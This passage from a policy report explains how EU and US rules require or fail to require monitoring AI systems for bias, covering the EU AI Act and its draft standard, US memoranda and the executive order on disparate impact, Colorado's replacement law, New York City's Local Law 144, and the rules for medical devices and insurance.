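Some of the conditions fit a single audit better than continuous monitoring. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must not give other parties access to the data, which could prevent several lenders from pooling records to study a small group. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. A lender that corrected a gap in March would still want to know in June whether the gap had returned. It could keep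 the monthly totals, which identify nobody, and collect data from new applicants, but it would have to justify that collection as strictly necessary.

### The draft standard on bias

Standards turn the Act's broad requirements into steps a company can follow. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what it would require.

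A provider would first identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would choose and justify a measure and set a tolerance before testing, then record these choices in a "bias profile". Setting the tolerance first prevents a provider from finding a 7-point gap and then deciding that 8 points is acceptable.

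The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, whereas most of the tests described earlier assume there is no problem until there is evidence of one. This requirement would help small groups, but it would be hard for providers to meet. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and a minority has 250 applicants a month. Even if the observed gap were zero, one month's data could not rule out a true gap of more than 5 points, so the provider would need to collect data for longer before it could pass.

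The draft standard's main weakness for continuous monitoring is that it requires providers to test the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore meet the standard without finding out whether loan officers override the score more often for one group.

Napolitano objects that the bias profile would go to the authorities but not to the public, and that most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Her example is Facebook's job ads. Global Witness, a campaign group, found that in France the platform showed ads for mechanics to women 6% of the time and ads for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that the delivery was discriminatory. Meta rejected the French ruling and argued that its system looks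 for the people most interested in an ad. The equality bodies used existing discrimination law, so a company can be liable for a system's live results without the AI Act, but they acted only because outsiders had investigated.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

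Discrimination isn't one of the four, though the first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final version also requires companies to consider other possible systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, so a company could decide to monitor discrimination. If it concluded that the risk wasn't systemic, the code wouldn't require it to track discrimination.

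### Two US government memoranda

The US has no general federal law that requires companies to monitor AI for bias. The clearest federal requirement applied to the government's own systems. It came from memorandum M-24-10, which the White House budget office issued in March 2024 and replaced with M-25-21 in April 2025.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
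| General monitoring | Watch for declining performance and for changes in the effect on rights and safety | Test and review for harm to performance and security, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Frequency | Human review at least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic human review, where feasible |
| Discrimination before use | Assess effects on equity and fairness, and reduce any discrimination found | Consider civil rights in the impact assessment |
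| Discrimination during use | Monitor specifically for discrimination against protected groups | No separate clause |
| If the agency can't fix the problem | Stop using a system whose discrimination it can't sufficiently reduce | Stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices |

M-25-21 kept M-24-10's general duty to monitor but loosened the timetable. It dropped the separate clause on looking for discrimination, leaving discrimination covered only as one possible kind of legal breach. A cautious agency might still compare groups under M-25-21. But an official who ran a benefits model without doing so had clearly missed a step under M-24-10, while under M-25-21 the official could say that nothing had suggested a breach of the law.

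### The order against disparate-impact liability

The law also came to cover unintentional discrimination. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the employer can justify the practice. The Supreme Court accepted this principle for employment in 1971, Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and the Court applied it to housing in 2015.

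The disparate impact doctrine is especially relevant to AI because a model has no intention to discriminate. In April 2024 federal agencies said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that existing law applied to automated systems as it did to other practices. The statement also pointed employers to guidance on how AI could cause disparate impact. It didn't require monitoring, but employers that knew regulators would look for unjustified gaps had good reason to look for them first.

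On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, whose stated policy is to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It told agencies to make enforcing laws on that basis a low priority. The order argues that the doctrine treats unequal results as a sign of discrimination even when everyone had an equal opportunity. It also argues that employers who fear lawsuits will balance their results by race instead of choosing on merit, which would be unfair and possibly unconstitutional.

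Critics, including civil rights organisations, reply that a gap alone has never been enough to establish liability. An employer can defend a test that screens out more of one group by showing that the job requires it. The critics also argue that a rule limited to intentional discrimination would miss most of the harm that software does, because plaintiffs can rarely prove intent. The racial gap in US tax audits, described earlier, is an example, since the selection software did not use race.

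The supporters' worry about racial balancing has some basis. A lender under pressure to close a gap could set a lower cut-off for one group, which would mean treating applicants differently because of race. But that worry is an objection to one remedy. A lender can also measure a gap, trace it to software that misreads foreign payslips, and fix the software without considering anyone's race in a decision.

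The order didn't repeal any statute, and people can still sue employers and landlords over disparate impact. Its effect is greatest where only the government can bring a case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, which cover many police forces and courts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had proposed removing it from the rules for lenders in November 2025.

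### Colorado's replaced law

Colorado came closest to a general duty to monitor private companies' AI for bias. Its 2024 act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to check each system for it at least once a year. The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that dropped the duty of care for developers and deployers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The replacement also dropped the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

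The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on informing people. If a model materially influences a decision to refuse a loan, the lender must explain the model's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring, but the law doesn't require deployers to monitor anything.

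Some of its provisions would still help someone measure bias. Developers must notify deployers of material updates, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. Developers' records include version numbers and lists of changes, which would help an analyst tell whether a gap opened with a new version. Existing liability for discrimination also remains, and a court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each is to blame. Neither can use a contract to shift its liability under Colorado's discrimination law to the other, except that a developer can do so if it has met its disclosure duties and the deployer uses the system in an unintended way. Developers therefore have some reason to care what happens after a sale.

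The law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that start date on 20 November. The detailed rules were still in draft when the attorney general's department held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) asked for at least another 12 months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The department offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

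California's new privacy-law rules on automated decisions start on the same day. The state's employment rules, in force since October 2025, may do more for bias monitoring. Bias testing is optional under the employment rules, but it is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded. This partly offsets the fear that measuring a gap only creates evidence against the employer.

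### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144 bars New York City employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

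Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only when a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't apply.

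In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaints line, operators misdirected 75% of them. The small number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers comply, especially since rejected candidates may not know that a tool was involved.

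Even full compliance wouldn't amount to continuous monitoring. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white applicants all year, but its rate for Black applicants drops from 57% to 42% after an update nine months in. The ratio of the two rates falls from 0.95 to 0.70, but if applications arrive evenly, the full-year ratio is 0.89. The audit would show the tool above the four-fifths threshold even though it had been below it since the update. The employer also has no duty to respond to the audit's findings.

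The law also allows several employers to rely on one audit of their combined data, as long as each has either contributed its own records or never used the tool before. This kind of pooling hid most of the gaps in Bommasani and colleagues' hiring study.

### Medical devices and insurance

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These reports concern individual events, so they are poorly suited to showing that a device misses slightly more cases in one group than in another. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers of AI devices report performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and describe how they would monitor the device after release. Such guidance isn't binding. Colorado's new law exempts devices under FDA oversight.

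EU medical device law already requires device makers to carry out post-market surveillance, and they can add the AI Act's monitoring to their existing plans. They have until August 2028 to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Insurance has the most explicit rules. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. It requires them to have a system for detecting such discrimination and to report what they have done to reduce it, including ongoing monitoring. Insurers covered by this law count as complying with Senate Bill 26-189 in their insurance business.

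New York State's insurance regulator is more specific about timing. In a circular letter of July 2024, it told insurers to test AI used in underwriting and pricing for unfair discrimination before introducing it, regularly afterwards, and whenever they make a material change. It suggested several measures, including the ratio of favourable outcomes between groups. The letter interprets existing law and isn't a new statute, but insurers have good reason to follow it because the regulator supervises them. These rules weaken the argument that bias monitoring is too vague or difficult to require, although insurers often lack data on race and have to estimate it.

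### What the rules leave open

To comply, an organisation usually still has to choose its own measure. New York City does prescribe one, the ratio of selection rates, which is easy to calculate but can't show whether a tool rejects well-qualified people from one group. The EU's draft standard lets the provider choose if it justifies the choice. In the lender's example, group B was worse off when measured by approval rate and group A when measured by equal opportunity, so a provider could reasonably defend a measure that happened to favour its model.

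None of the main rules sets a limit on the gap either. An employer in New York City could publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply with Local Law 144, though the published figure might help a rejected candidate sue under discrimination law. Under the EU's draft standard, the provider sets its own tolerance.

The rules on frequency are similarly loose. New York City requires a yearly audit, while Article 72 sets no interval. A fixed interval would be a poor substitute for a rule tied to events, because a provider can replace a model overnight. The rule in New York State's circular letter, to test regularly and after every material change, suits these systems better.

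New York City requires employers to publish their results, while the EU's rules mostly limit access to companies and authorities. However, the 2026 amendment lets national equality bodies obtain compliance documents through the authorities that supervise AI products. This could help, but only if someone has compared live results by group and the documents include that comparison.

Penalties vary widely. Failing to meet a provider's or deployer's main duties under the AI Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Colorado's penalties reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff, but only for breaking rules such as those on notices, records and human review. New York City can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,000. A company might give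 that figure little weight if it expected two complaints every two years and one finding in 32 reviews.
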